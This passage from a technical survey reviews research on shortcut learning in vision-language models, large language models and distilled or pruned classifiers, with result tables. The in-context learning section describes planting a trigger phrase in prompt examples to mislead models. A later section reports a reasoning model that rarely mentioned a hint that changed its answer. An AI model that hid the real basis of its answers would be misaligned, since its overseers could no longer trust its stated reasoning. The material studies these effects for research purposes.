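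Limited ability does not fully explain why the models rely on these cues. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on generated images for some of the cues and tested it on original questions about others. Accuracy on those questions rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. They conclude that the models need some of these shortcuts for their usual performance. The model may instead have learned to reject whatever answer the scene first suggests, since that answer was wrong in every image used for fine-tuning. Adding ordinary questions to the fine-tuning data gave intermediate accuracies of 64.8% on the unseen cues and 74.5% on ordinary questions.

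## Large language models given shortcuts in prompts and training data

A large language model can infer a task from a few labelled examples placed in the prompt before the item to classify, without further training. This is called in-context learning. Several studies report that larger models rely more on shortcuts in this setting, which is the main evidence against the view that larger models are less prone to them.

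### A meaningless trigger in the examples

In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) gave language models four examples from tasks such as SST-2, in which the model labels film reviews as positive or negative. They added a trigger to the end of every example with one label, such as positive. The trigger was either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut". They then added the same trigger to test reviews with the other label. A model that has learned to answer "positive" whenever the trigger appears gets these reviews wrong.

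On SST-2, the word trigger lowered accuracy by 5.8 points for OPT-1.3B and by 20.6 points for OPT-13B, which is ten times as large. Averaged over three datasets, accuracy fell by 1 point for GPT2-base and 34 points for GPT2-large. The triggers did little harm when they appeared only in the prompt and not in the test reviews, changing accuracy by less than seven points. Tang and colleagues concluded that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts.

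The GPT-2 comparison is weak evidence for this. GPT2-base scored between 50% and 52% on ordinary reviews, so it had not learned the task from the examples. Its small drop in accuracy may only mean that it had not learned the trigger either. However, it could follow the stronger sentence trigger, which reduced its accuracy on CR, a set of product reviews, from 52% to 10%.

The OPT models could all do the tasks. The table averages their results over four datasets and both triggers.

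| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Loss with misleading trigger | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 84.1% | 19.2 | 64.9% |
| OPT-2.7B | 82.7% | 18.2 | 64.6% |
| OPT-6.7B | 86.8% | 19.5 | 67.3% |
| OPT-13B | 90.0% | 25.9 | 64.1% |

OPT-13B lost the most accuracy, but the three smaller models show no clear trend. OPT-13B also had the highest ordinary accuracy, and with the misleading trigger it was about as accurate as OPT-1.3B. The ranking also varied by test, and OPT-13B lost the least of the four with the sentence trigger on CR. Larger size clearly did not protect these models, but the results don't establish that it made them more vulnerable.

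In another task, the models had to copy the name of a film's director or a flight's departure date from a text. The researchers put marks such as "##" around the right answer in the examples and around something else in the test text. Tang and colleagues report the same effect of model size here, but this contradicts their own figures, in which OPT-13B lost less accuracy than OPT-1.3B on both datasets with both kinds of trigger.

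GPT-2 and OPT date from 2019 and 2022, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest.

### Why a good learner picks up triggers

In-context learning does not change the model's parameters. In fine-tuning, thousands of examples each change the parameters slightly, and rare counterexamples can eventually correct an early shortcut. Tang and colleagues' prompts contained no counterexamples, because every example with the trigger had one label and every example without it had the other. The trigger and the sentiment therefore explained the labels equally well, as location and shape did for the stars and moons, so only what the model had learned in pretraining could lead it to use sentiment instead of the trigger.

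A model that is good at in-context learning can adopt whatever rule the examples seem to follow, including an accidental one. Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, suggest that this explains the reported size effect, because larger models can learn new links between inputs and labels from a prompt, while smaller ones often cannot. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. In its analysis, smaller models concentrate on the most important hidden features, while larger ones cover more features and are more easily distracted.

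In one betting task, the model has to decide whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. In the prompt's examples, good bets win and bad bets lose, so the outcome predicts the right answer. In the test questions, this pattern is reversed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) shows results from 2023 in which models trained with little computation scored around chance, while those trained with more than about 10²² arithmetic operations scored below it. Apparently, the larger models had learned to judge bets by their outcomes, and the smaller ones had learned neither that rule nor the correct one.

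Two of Tang and colleagues' results fit this explanation less well. In prompts with eight examples, putting the trigger in one example did more harm than putting it in four. Four triggers placed at random would all fall on a given label one time in 70, while a single trigger would do so half the time. The single trigger is therefore weaker evidence of a link between trigger and label, and sensible use of that evidence would give it less influence. Using more examples also reduced the harm, although it made the link less likely to be a coincidence. The models may partly have copied the label of whichever example was most similar to the test review.

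### Shortcuts that the model already has

A large general model can also bring shortcuts from its own training to a task. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) looked for these with Shortcut Suite, a set of inference tests. Three of its six shortcuts are the word-overlap rules from HANS. For the others, the researchers altered MNLI pairs without changing the right answer, for example by adding "and green is not red" to the hypothesis or rewriting the premise in biblical English.

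The study compared prompts with instructions only, with three added MNLI examples, and with a request to reason step by step but no examples. The table gives average accuracy over the three HANS shortcuts, separately for pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer and pairs where it gives the wrong one.

| Model | Agrees, instructions only | Misleads, instructions only | Agrees, three examples | Misleads, three examples | Agrees, step by step | Misleads, step by step |
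|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 70.1% | 37.3% | 58.6% | 56.0% | 65.8% | 40.7% |
| Llama 2, 13B | 98.2% | 16.3% | 92.4% | 24.3% | 55.4% | 57.7% |
| Llama 2, 70B | 68.8% | 43.1% | 99.8% | 2.8% | 72.0% | 46.6% |
| GPT-4 | 96.4% | 84.5% | 94.0% | 87.5% | 96.0% | 85.1% |

Yuan and colleagues concluded that larger models rely more on shortcuts, both with and without examples in the prompt. For Llama 2, reliance rose steadily with size only when examples were given, and the 70B model then answered "entailment" for nearly every pair. With instructions only, the 70B model did best of the three on misleading pairs and the 13B model did worst. The 7B model's apparent resistance to shortcuts with examples probably reflects a lack of skill, since it scored 40% on ordinary MNLI pairs, where guessing gives 33%, and not far above 50% on both halves of HANS.

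GPT-4 was among the least affected models on HANS. It is probably larger than any Llama 2 model, though OpenAI has not published its size. However, adding a true statement with a negation to the hypothesis reduced GPT-4's MNLI accuracy from 85.6% to 54.3%.

Step-by-step reasoning often helped, but it sometimes lowered accuracy on other examples. On the part of HANS about complete grammatical units, it raised Llama 3 70B's accuracy from 11.1% to 71.6% on misleading pairs but lowered it from 83.9% to 48.5% on the others. In vision-language models, *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) found that such reasoning reduced but did not eliminate cases in which a larger model did worse than a smaller one.

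GPT-3.5's accuracy also depended on which examples the prompt included. Three MNLI examples reduced its accuracy on the misleading HANS pairs from 61% to 24%. With examples from the challenge sets instead, its accuracy stayed at about 61% on the misleading pairs and rose from 65% to 83% on the other pairs. Yuan and colleagues describe these examples as still worse than none, but the average of the two accuracies was nine points higher with them than without.

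### Models that reason for longer

Reasoning models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* that longer reasoning can make them rely more on spurious features. They asked models to predict students' grades from features such as hours of study, sleep and stress. Hours of study predicted grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. When Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer without examples, its predictions depended less on hours of study and more on sleep and stress, and its errors grew. Qwen3-32B, however, improved when asked to reason for longer.

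Giving the models 8 or 16 examples of other students reduced their errors and largely removed the effect of reasoning length. The researchers chose these examples at random from real data, with no planted trigger, so the examples helped by showing that study mattered most.

The same researchers also added irrelevant statements about probability to trivial counting questions. With five such statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy was about 70% for the shortest of its five attempts at each question and 30% for the longest. This does not prove that longer reasoning caused the errors, since a model may write more after it has already made a mistake. When the researchers set the reasoning length themselves, R1's accuracy hardly changed as the length increased, but Claude Opus 4's still fell.

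A model's written reasoning also doesn't reliably reveal a shortcut. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) describes a test in which each example in the prompt had a black square beside the right option. When a square in the test question led DeepSeek R1 to change its answer, the model mentioned the square only 25% of the time. The best model without extended reasoning mentioned it 3% of the time.

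### Spurious patterns in fine-tuning data

Large models can also learn shortcuts through fine-tuning. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on data in which 10% or 90% of the examples had a spurious pattern. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate good answers, and two methods, DPO and KTO, that also learn from bad answers.

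The most harmful pattern was in questions about a text, where the preferred response in every affected example was "no answer". The table gives accuracy on ordinary questions of this type when 10% and 90% of the training examples were affected.

| Training method | 3B | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 44.2% → 12.2% | 48.2% → 13.3% | 47.2% → 7.0% |
| KTO | 28.2% → 21.9% | 29.7% → 6.9% | 34.1% → 31.2% |
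| DPO | 26.7% → 26.9% | 31.3% → 25.0% | 34.8% → 33.3% |

The 70B model lost the most accuracy with SFT but very little with the other methods, so the effect of size depended on the training method. Shuieh and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more robust overall but call the evidence inconclusive.

Many of the other patterns hardly changed accuracy, but the models may still have learned them. In one mathematics task, correct solutions always contained a common word such as "the" or "number". A model can learn to include that word and still solve the problem. Detecting the shortcut would have required a test in which following the pattern led to a wrong answer.

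Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025), in *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-Tuning Data Contamination*, corrupted 25% to 100% of the answers in the training data of 23 models with between 270 million and 4 billion parameters. When a quarter of the answers were spelled backwards, nearly all the models learned to write backwards, and their accuracy fell close to zero even after the researchers reversed the text again. Reversing only the word order did less damage, and average accuracy was about 45% at the same level of corruption.

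When trained on deliberately false answers, the larger models learned to imitate them more readily, which the researchers call a "capability curse". This is not a shortcut in the usual sense, because the answers themselves were wrong and no feature of the questions was spuriously linked to the right answer. The largest model had only 4 billion parameters, so the result does not show what happens in large general models.

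### Unintended cues in recent models

The most informative tests of recent models are for shortcuts that developers introduced by accident. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studies such shortcuts in post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. At this stage developers combine many datasets, each meant to teach a particular behaviour. If one dataset has an unusual style, the model may learn to use that style as a cue for the behaviour.

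When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 said the sum was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. It also answered "no" to "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 trials, but never did so when the question was worded "2+5=7?".

Murray and colleagues built an automated search for such failures and found them in Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1, all released in late 2025. Within the Claude family, 52% of the final search results for Haiku, the smallest model, were unjustified contradictions of the user, compared with 39% for Sonnet and 9% for Opus, the largest. Opus, however, had the highest share of results showing unnecessary computer code, at 32%. Because the search was designed to find failures, these figures do not measure how often the models fail in ordinary use.

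Outsiders cannot inspect the training data of those models, so the researchers looked for causes in Tülu 3, an open model with public post-training data. About 250 of its training examples contain responses that reject false claims in questions such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?". Tülu 3 also learned to reject true claims in questions of the same form, such as the claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When the researchers trained models on different mixtures of data, removing the false claims or adding true ones reduced the error, which is good evidence that the form of the question had become a shortcut.

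Tülu 3 also allows an unusually direct comparison of sizes, because its versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters share supervised fine-tuning data. Murray and colleagues measured the effect of three unintended cues, including questions in Malay or Indonesian, which tended to get short answers. All three models had learned the cues. The smallest followed them most consistently, but there was no clear trend with size. The researchers worked mainly with the 8B version, so they may have been more likely to find cues that affect it strongly.

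Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful actions, can also create shortcuts. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes an agent trained on factual questions, some of which carried a tag suggesting web search. When the tag later appeared on mathematics problems, the agent made many more unnecessary searches, up 39.2 points on one test set. A similar tag for computer code, placed on mathematics problems during training, had little effect on factual questions. The agent had improved at factual questions during training but hardly at mathematics, so it may have learned the cue only where it was also learning the task. This would resemble the result for GPT2-base, which learned neither the sentiment task nor the word trigger.

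### A large model as an alternative to a small one

None of these studies compares a prompted large model with a small task model on the same task, so the closest comparison combines results from different papers. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 given only instructions averaged 90% over the two halves of HANS, at least 20 points above fine-tuned BERT-base in Bhargava and colleagues' experiments. HANS has been public since 2019, so GPT-4 may have seen some of it in training. Even so, when the only available training data contain a strong shortcut, prompting a capable general model may work much better than fine-tuning a small one on them.

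That advantage may not hold for other shortcuts, as GPT-4's 31-point loss from an added negation shows. A developer can remove a misleading pattern from a prompt by changing the examples, without retraining the model. Shortcuts from the model's training are harder to find and remove, because the developer usually cannot see the data that caused them. Before replacing a small task model with a large one, the developer therefore needs to test both on counterexamples from the task, using the exact prompt planned for the large model.

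## Language models compressed before fine-tuning

Developers who want a small language model often take one that someone else has already compressed and fine-tune it on labels for their own task. The compressed model is a student that learned to imitate a larger, general pretrained model on ordinary text rather than on a particular task. DistilBERT, for example, learned from BERT-base this way and has 6 layers instead of 12.

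No teacher takes part in fine-tuning, so the student cannot copy a shortcut from a teacher's answers to the task. The earlier distillation can only affect which features the student starts with. To isolate that effect, researchers have to compare DistilBERT with an undistilled model of the same size after fine-tuning both on the same labels.

### DistilBERT and MiniLM on challenge sets

Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) made both this comparison and the one with the full BERT-base in *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*. They tested DistilBERT and MiniLM, a student trained to imitate BERT's attention patterns. Their two controls were a truncated BERT, which keeps only the first six layers, and a six-layer model pretrained from scratch without a teacher. All four small models have 66 million parameters. They fine-tuned every model for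 five epochs and averaged the results of three runs.

They used three tasks. The first was MNLI, with HANS as the challenge set. The second was FEVER, in which a model decides whether evidence supports a claim. The wording of the claim often reveals the answer, and two "symmetric" test sets remove that clue. The third was Quora Question Pairs (QQP), with two versions of the word-order challenge set PAWS, one built from Quora questions and one from Wikipedia sentences.

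| Test set | BERT-base | DistilBERT | MiniLM | Truncated BERT | Six layers from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.2% | 82.3% | 83.1% | 80.8% | 81.6% |
| HANS | 59.8% | 51.2% | 51.4% | 51.6% | 52.2% |
| FEVER | 86.2% | 84.5% | 84.2% | 84.4% | 85.8% |
| FEVER, symmetric set 1 | 58.9% | 51.9% | 53.4% | 52.6% | 54.7% |
| FEVER, symmetric set 2 | 64.5% | 60.4% | 60.7% | 60.4% | 62.6% |
| QQP | 90.9% | 89.9% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
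| PAWS, Wikipedia | 48.9% | 48.1% | 46.8% | 46.0% | 46.4% |
| PAWS, Quora | 34.7% | 34.6% | 31.0% | 32.4% | 33.9% |

DistilBERT is 1.9 points below BERT-base on MNLI but 8.6 points below it on HANS. To summarise such differences, Du and colleagues defined a relative bias. They first calculate the share of its ordinary accuracy that a model loses on the challenge set, then divide the compressed model's share by BERT-base's:

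$$\Delta = \frac{A_{\text{ordinary}}-A_{\text{challenge}}}{A_{\text{ordinary}}}, \qquad F_{\text{bias}} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{compressed}}}{\Delta_{\text{BERT-base}}}.$$

For DistilBERT on MNLI, Δ is (82.3 − 51.2)/82.3 = 0.378. For BERT-base, it is (84.2 − 59.8)/84.2 = 0.290. The ratio is about 1.30, although the paper reports 1.289. A ratio above 1 means the compressed model loses a larger share of its accuracy than BERT-base.

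| Model | Relative bias, MNLI | Relative bias, FEVER | Relative bias, QQP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 1.289 | 1.183 | 1.006 | 1.159 |
| MiniLM | 1.309 | 1.137 | 1.039 | 1.162 |
| Truncated BERT | 1.247 | 1.163 | 1.056 | 1.155 |
| Six layers from scratch | 1.229 | 1.115 | 1.045 | 1.130 |

The pattern is weaker on FEVER than on MNLI, and nearly absent on QQP.

### Does distillation itself add to the problem?

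Du and colleagues concluded that it does, because the distilled models have higher average ratios than the two controls. But DistilBERT's average exceeds the truncated model's by only 0.004, and on QQP both distilled models have lower ratios than both controls.

The ratio also makes a model look more biased when it does better on the ordinary test. DistilBERT and the truncated BERT differ by only 0.4 points on HANS. If DistilBERT had scored as low on MNLI as the truncated model, its ratio would have been about 1.26 instead of 1.30, so most of the difference between the two models' ratios on this task comes from DistilBERT's better MNLI accuracy. The problem is worse for very small models. In the size comparison described earlier, BERT-tiny scored 64.5% on MNLI and 50% on HANS. That would give it a ratio of 0.78, making it appear less biased than BERT-base, although it follows the word-overlap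 shortcut almost without exception.

HANS is not useful for ranking the four small models because they all score between 51.2% and 52.2%, barely above the 50% that a model relying entirely on the shortcut would get. The Quora version of PAWS has the same limitation, since always answering "duplicate" would score 28%.

The best evidence for the researchers' conclusion comes from FEVER, where the six-layer model without a teacher beat DistilBERT by 2.8 and 2.2 points on the symmetric sets. But each set has only 712 examples, so a single score has a standard error of almost two points. The model without a teacher also did better on ordinary FEVER examples. The experiment therefore shows that these small models do worse than BERT-base on most of the challenge sets, but gives little reason to attribute this to distillation rather than size.

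Even the size of the loss relative to BERT-base is uncertain, because BERT-base's HANS score varies so much. McCoy and colleagues' 100 training runs averaged about 57% over all of HANS. Ravuru and Srivastava measured 52.4%, with accuracies of 10%, 1% and 5% on the counterexamples to the three overlap shortcuts. Their full-size BERT-base did about as badly as Du and colleagues' distilled models. If the baseline were 52.4% instead of 59.8%, DistilBERT's ratio on MNLI would be 1.00.

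### Later tests of distilled models

Worst-group accuracy on MNLI avoids the problem of scores that are all close to chance. In *Are Compressed Language Models Less Subgroup Robust?*, Gee, Zugarini and Quadrianto (2024) grouped the test pairs by label and by whether the hypothesis contains a negation word, then fine-tuned 18 compressed versions of BERT five times each. BERT-base scored 82.6% on average and 64.1% on its worst group, while DistilBERT scored 80.1% and 58.4%. DistilBERT's accuracy was therefore 2.5 points lower on average but 5.7 points lower on its worst group.

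When the researchers reduced the task to two labels at a time, nearly all of this extra loss occurred in distinguishing contradictions from neutral pairs. DistilBERT's worst-group accuracy was 5.8 points below BERT-base's on that task, but only about one point below it on the two tasks that included entailment. Stronger reliance on the negation shortcut would also do the most harm when distinguishing contradictions from neutral pairs.

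How a model is distilled matters as well as its size. TinyBERT, another six-layer student, reached 72.7% on its worst group, well above BERT-base. Gee and colleagues suspected that its published parameters already came partly from distillation on MNLI. A version they distilled themselves on Wikipedia text alone scored 54.0% on its worst group, lower than DistilBERT.

Most compressed models beat BERT-base's worst-group accuracy of 52.2% in detecting toxic comments, where group mentions are the spurious feature. Even BERT-tiny reached 54.3%, though DistilBERT scored 50.4%. Gee and colleagues suggest that a smaller model overfits less on this dataset. But accuracy rose on toxic comments both with and without a group mention, so the smaller models may just label more comments as toxic.

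RoBERTa also loses accuracy on HANS when it is distilled. DistilRoBERTa, a six-layer version with 82 million parameters, scored 58.6% in *How to Select One Among All?* (Li, Rashid and colleagues, 2021), 58.9% in *MATE-KD* (2021) and 59.9% in *Distilling Robustness into Natural Language Inference Models with Domain-Targeted Augmentation* (Stacey and Rei, 2023). RoBERTa-base, the model it was distilled from, scored 68.3% in *A Win-win Deal* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2022), so the loss is about nine points, close to DistilBERT's. Other papers report higher scores for RoBERTa-base, so the loss may be larger. *How to Select One Among All?* compares DistilRoBERTa with RoBERTa-large, which scored 78.2%, but this comparison is less fair because RoBERTa-large has more than four times as many parameters as DistilRoBERTa.

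DistilRoBERTa still does about as well as Du and colleagues' full BERT-base on both MNLI and HANS. The quality of the original model may therefore matter as much to a developer choosing a small model as whether it has been compressed. None of these papers tested an undistilled RoBERTa of the same size, so their results don't show whether distillation adds to the loss.

### Pruning

Pruning makes a model smaller by setting some of its parameters to zero, usually those with the smallest absolute values. The share of parameters set to zero is called the sparsity. Du and colleagues pruned BERT-base while fine-tuning it on each task. Gee and colleagues also pruned individual parameters from BERT-base and measured worst-group accuracy on MNLI.

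| Sparsity | MNLI, Du and colleagues | HANS, Du and colleagues | MNLI, Gee and colleagues | Worst group, Gee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.2% | 59.8% | 82.6% | 64.1% |
| 20% | 84.4% | 55.5% | 81.9% | 66.2% |
| 40% | 84.0% | 54.7% | 81.8% | 67.3% |
| 60% | 83.4% | 52.8% | 81.4% | 63.1% |
| 70% | 81.8% | 52.2% | – | – |
| 80% | – | – | 74.3% | 40.3% |

In Du and colleagues' experiments, pruning to 70% sparsity lowered accuracy by 2.4 points on MNLI and 7.6 on HANS. At 20% sparsity, MNLI accuracy was slightly higher than in the unpruned model, but HANS accuracy had already fallen by more than half of the 7.6 points. Removing 28 of BERT's 144 attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, changed MNLI accuracy by at most 0.2 points but lowered HANS accuracy to between 53.7% and 55.5%.

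The researchers also used a hypothesis-only classifier to split MNLI into easy and hard parts, and compared accuracy on each. The gap grew from 16.1 points at 40% sparsity to 22.7 points at 85%. Greater reliance on shortcuts would widen the gap, but a model that is losing skill in general could also fail first on the harder pairs.

Gee and colleagues' results suggest that moderate pruning does no harm, at least for the negation shortcut. Liu and colleagues even found small improvements on HANS and PAWS after ordinary pruning, and noted that their conclusions differ from those of Du and colleagues.

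Training time may explain part of this disagreement. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the full BERT-base for three epochs on MNLI, then trained it for five more while pruning it. Du and colleagues gave every model five epochs in total, so their pruned models had no extra time to adjust to the missing parameters. Counterexamples take longer to learn than typical examples, so the extra training would help Liu and colleagues' pruned models, while the lack of it would hold back Du and colleagues'.

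Liu and colleagues also showed that a model which relies on a shortcut can contain a much better subnetwork. They took a fine-tuned BERT-base, kept its parameter values fixed and learned only which parameters to remove, using training examples from both MNLI and HANS. At sparsities from 20% to 70%, the remaining network scored nearly 100% on HANS and stayed close to the full model on MNLI. This shows that BERT-base had enough parameters to handle the HANS sentences. It does not show that the network understood grammar in general, because the HANS training and test sentences come from the same templates.

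Pruning can still help without any HANS examples if it uses a debiasing method. When Liu and colleagues removed half of RoBERTa-base's prunable parameters using the product-of-experts method, HANS accuracy rose from 68.3% to 75.2%, while MNLI accuracy fell by less than two points. The full RoBERTa-base reached 76.2% with the same debiasing method, so the gain came from the method, not the smaller size.

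### Pruned image models

Separating shortcuts from general loss of accuracy is similarly difficult in research on image models. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) pruned 95% of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise blond hair in CelebA. Average accuracy fell only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the share of non-blond men misclassified as blond rose by half, from 0.9% to about 1.4%. The same error for women rose by only 6% in relative terms. Hooker and colleagues concluded that compression amplifies bias against rare groups.

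The gender shortcut causes a different error. A network that relies on gender labels men as not blond, so it misses blond men. After pruning, the miss rate rose from 62.7% to about 68% for blond men and from 19.1% to about 27% for blond women, so the gap between them narrowed slightly, from about 44 points to 41. The pruned network became worse at recognising blond hair in both groups, with no sign of greater reliance on gender.

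Later work found that the damage depends on how many parameters a developer removes. In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023) pruned networks to less than 10% of their parameters without lowering accuracy or substantially increasing bias, though bias did grow at higher sparsity. Developers can also choose which parameters to remove so that a model relies less on spurious features. The method for doing this in *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) worked best on CelebA at 40% to 50% sparsity. Beyond 70%, both average and worst-group accuracy fell.

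### Softening the targets for easy examples

Du and colleagues observed that compressed models were overconfident on easy examples, and designed a remedy that adds a teacher to the fine-tuning stage. They first estimate how difficult each training example is. To do this, they prune BERT-base to five sparsity levels and calculate the variance v of the five models' losses on the example. An easy example has a low variance because even a heavily pruned model gets it right. On MNLI, this method agreed with the hypothesis-only split into easy and hard pairs 82.8% of the time. They then rescale the variance to a difficulty score between α and 1:

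$$d_i = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{v_i-v_{\min}}{v_{\max}-v_{\min}}.$$

Next, they fine-tune an ordinary BERT-base as the teacher, raise its probability p for each label j to the power d, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

$$s_{i,j} = \frac{p_{i,j}^{\,d_i}}{\sum_k p_{i,k}^{\,d_i}}.$$

This is equivalent to giving each example its own temperature of 1/d. For MNLI, α is 0.5. If the teacher gives the three labels 98%, 1% and 1% on one of the easiest pairs, the student's targets become about 83%, 8% and 8%. On the hardest pair, the teacher's probabilities are unchanged. Training therefore pushes the student less strongly toward high confidence on pairs that a shortcut can solve. The student's training loss gives these targets a weight of 0.9 and the dataset's labels 0.1.

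The table shows the results for MiniLM.

| Fine-tuning method | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 83.1% | 51.4% |
| Ordinary distillation from fine-tuned BERT-base | 83.1% | 53.7% |
| The same, with equal softening for all examples | 82.7% | 53.8% |
| Labels, with extra weight on BERT-base's errors | 82.8% | 55.7% |
| Distillation with softening by difficulty | 83.7% | 57.8% |

The full method scored 6.4 points higher on HANS than the label-only baseline. Ordinary distillation accounts for 2.3 of these points, and softening by difficulty added about four. The student still scored two points below its teacher. The full method beat the label-only baseline by 4.6 and 2.6 points on the symmetric FEVER sets, but by only 0.2 on the Wikipedia version of PAWS. For a BERT-base model pruned to 40% sparsity, the method raised HANS accuracy from 54.7% to 58.6%.

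These gains may not come from choosing examples by difficulty. The version that softened all examples equally used d = 0.9, while the full method could go as low as 0.5, so stronger softening might explain some of the difference. Du and colleagues reported only overall HANS accuracy, which a student could raise by answering "entailment" less often, if it gained more on the misleading pairs than it lost on the others. It could do this without learning much more about grammar.

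Stacey and Rei later retested equal softening with a BERT of 4.4 million parameters, and it made no difference. The student scored 60.1% on the hard part of SNLI with softening and 60.0% with ordinary distillation. They did not test softening by difficulty. Repeating the examples that the student itself got wrong during distillation raised its accuracy to 65.9%.

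## Distilling teachers trained to avoid shortcuts

A student trained on skewed data may not learn a teacher's rule, even when the teacher has been debiased. How much of the rule it learns depends heavily on the weight its loss gives to the dataset's labels.

### A debiased bird classifier and its students

Lee and Lee trained their Waterbirds teacher, a ResNet-50, with group DRO, a method that minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss:

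$$\min_f \max_{(y,a)} \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(y,f(x)) \mid y,a\right].$$

Group DRO requires a background label for every training image. The student, a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, was trained without these labels, though a small validation set used to choose settings had them. The researchers repeated the experiment on CelebA, and on toxic comments with BERT as the teacher and DistilBERT as the student. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs for the small models.

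| Model | Waterbirds | CelebA | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased teacher | 90.8% | 90.7% | 78.9% |
| Small model, ordinary training | 33.8% | 44.1% | 57.5% |
| Student, half the weight on labels | 67.9% | 62.0% | 69.1% |
| Student, teacher's outputs alone | 84.9% | 84.4% | 74.0% |
| Small model debiased with group DRO | 81.1% | 86.4% | 77.3% |

Whether distillation appears to increase or reduce robustness depends on the baseline, so the next table shows how many percentage points each Waterbirds student is above or below three other models.

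| Compared with | Half the weight on labels | Teacher's outputs alone |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher | −22.9 | −5.9 |
| The small model under ordinary training | +34.1 | +51.1 |
| The small model debiased directly | −13.2 | +3.8 |

The comparison with the directly debiased model matters most to developers who have group annotations. Training on the teacher's outputs alone beat direct debiasing on Waterbirds, but did 2.0 points worse on CelebA and 3.3 points worse on toxic comments.

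The label-only baseline is also unstable. Lee and Lee added a few layers to their small image models to make them similar in size. Without these layers, the ResNet-18 trained only on labels scored 18.6% on Waterbirds instead of 33.8%, while the student trained only on the teacher's outputs hardly changed, at 84.7%. The measured benefit of distillation therefore rises from 51 to 66 points, almost entirely because the baseline got worse.

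*Adaptive Group Robust Ensemble Knowledge Distillation* (Kenfack, Aïvodji and Ebrahimi Kahou, 2024), which studies distillation from several debiased teachers at once, cites earlier findings that distilling a complex teacher into a simpler student amplifies performance differences between groups. In Lee and Lee's Waterbirds results, the student had a larger gap between average and worst-group accuracy than the teacher, but a much smaller one than the small model under ordinary training. The gap was 1.1 points for the teacher, 3.7 for the student trained on outputs alone and 41.2 for the ordinarily trained model.

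### Why correct labels can do harm

Giving half the weight to labels cost Lee and Lee's students 17 points on Waterbirds, 22 on CelebA and 5 on toxic comments. Yet the labels are correct, even for ducks on grass. The researchers did not isolate the cause, but the loss function suggests one. Let q be the probability that the teacher gives to the correct label. At a temperature of 1, mixing the two losses is equivalent to training the student towards a single target probability:

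$$t = (1-\alpha) + \alpha q.$$

Suppose the teacher gives "waterbird" a probability of 90% for every waterbird, whatever the background. A student that uses both the bird and the background might give 97% when the background is water. If the student is trained only on the teacher's probabilities (α = 1), the extra confidence adds 0.053 to the loss on each such image. If the teacher and the labels are weighted equally (α = 0.5), the target is 95%, and an answer of 97% adds 0.006. With labels alone, 97% has a lower loss than 90%, so training rewards the student for using the background.

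Lee and Lee used a temperature of 4. The two terms do not combine as simply at that temperature, but the labels still push the student towards full confidence. Their printed loss also lacks the T² factor that keeps the terms balanced. If they omitted it in training too, the labels had much more influence than their weight of one half would otherwise give them.

The theorem of Nagarajan and colleagues implies the opposite advice, because training on labels counteracts a teacher's exaggerated reliance on strong features. However, the theorem concerns a teacher trained without debiasing.

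Results with a different teacher fit this explanation. Lee and Lee trained another ResNet-50 with Just Train Twice (JTT), which trains an ordinary model and then trains a new one with extra weight on the examples the first misclassified. This teacher had a worst-group accuracy of 86.0% on Waterbirds. The student trained on the teacher's outputs alone reached 73.6%, which is 40 points above the label-only baseline but below the 80.5% of a ResNet-18 trained with JTT and no teacher.

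The JTT teacher had classified every Waterbirds training image correctly, and Lee and Lee attribute the poor transfer to overfitting. Its outputs on those images were probably close to the labels, so imitating them would be much like training on the labels. On CelebA, the JTT teacher, its student and the small JTT model all scored about 77% to 78%.

### Copying the teacher's last layer

To transfer more of the teacher's robustness, Lee and Lee designed DeTT (debiasing by teacher transplanting). It builds on earlier evidence that retraining only a network's last layer can remove much of the network's reliance on a shortcut. That layer converts internal features into class scores.

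DeTT begins by training an ordinary small model and recording which training images it gets wrong, since many of these are counterexamples. The student then receives a frozen copy of the teacher's last layer. A ResNet-18 produces fewer features than this layer expects, so a small trainable module, the projector, converts them. Finally, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's features φ, by minimising

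$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \left\lVert \phi_{\text{student}}(x_i)-\phi_{\text{teacher}}(x_i)\right\rVert^2.$$

The weight w is 50 for images that the ordinary model got wrong and 1 for the rest. The method uses the labels only to find those images, so training does not directly push the student to be more confident than its teacher.

DeTT reached a worst-group accuracy of 87.5% on Waterbirds. The table shows how much each part contributed.

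| What the student imitates | Extra weight on likely counterexamples | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | No | 84.9% | 84.4% |
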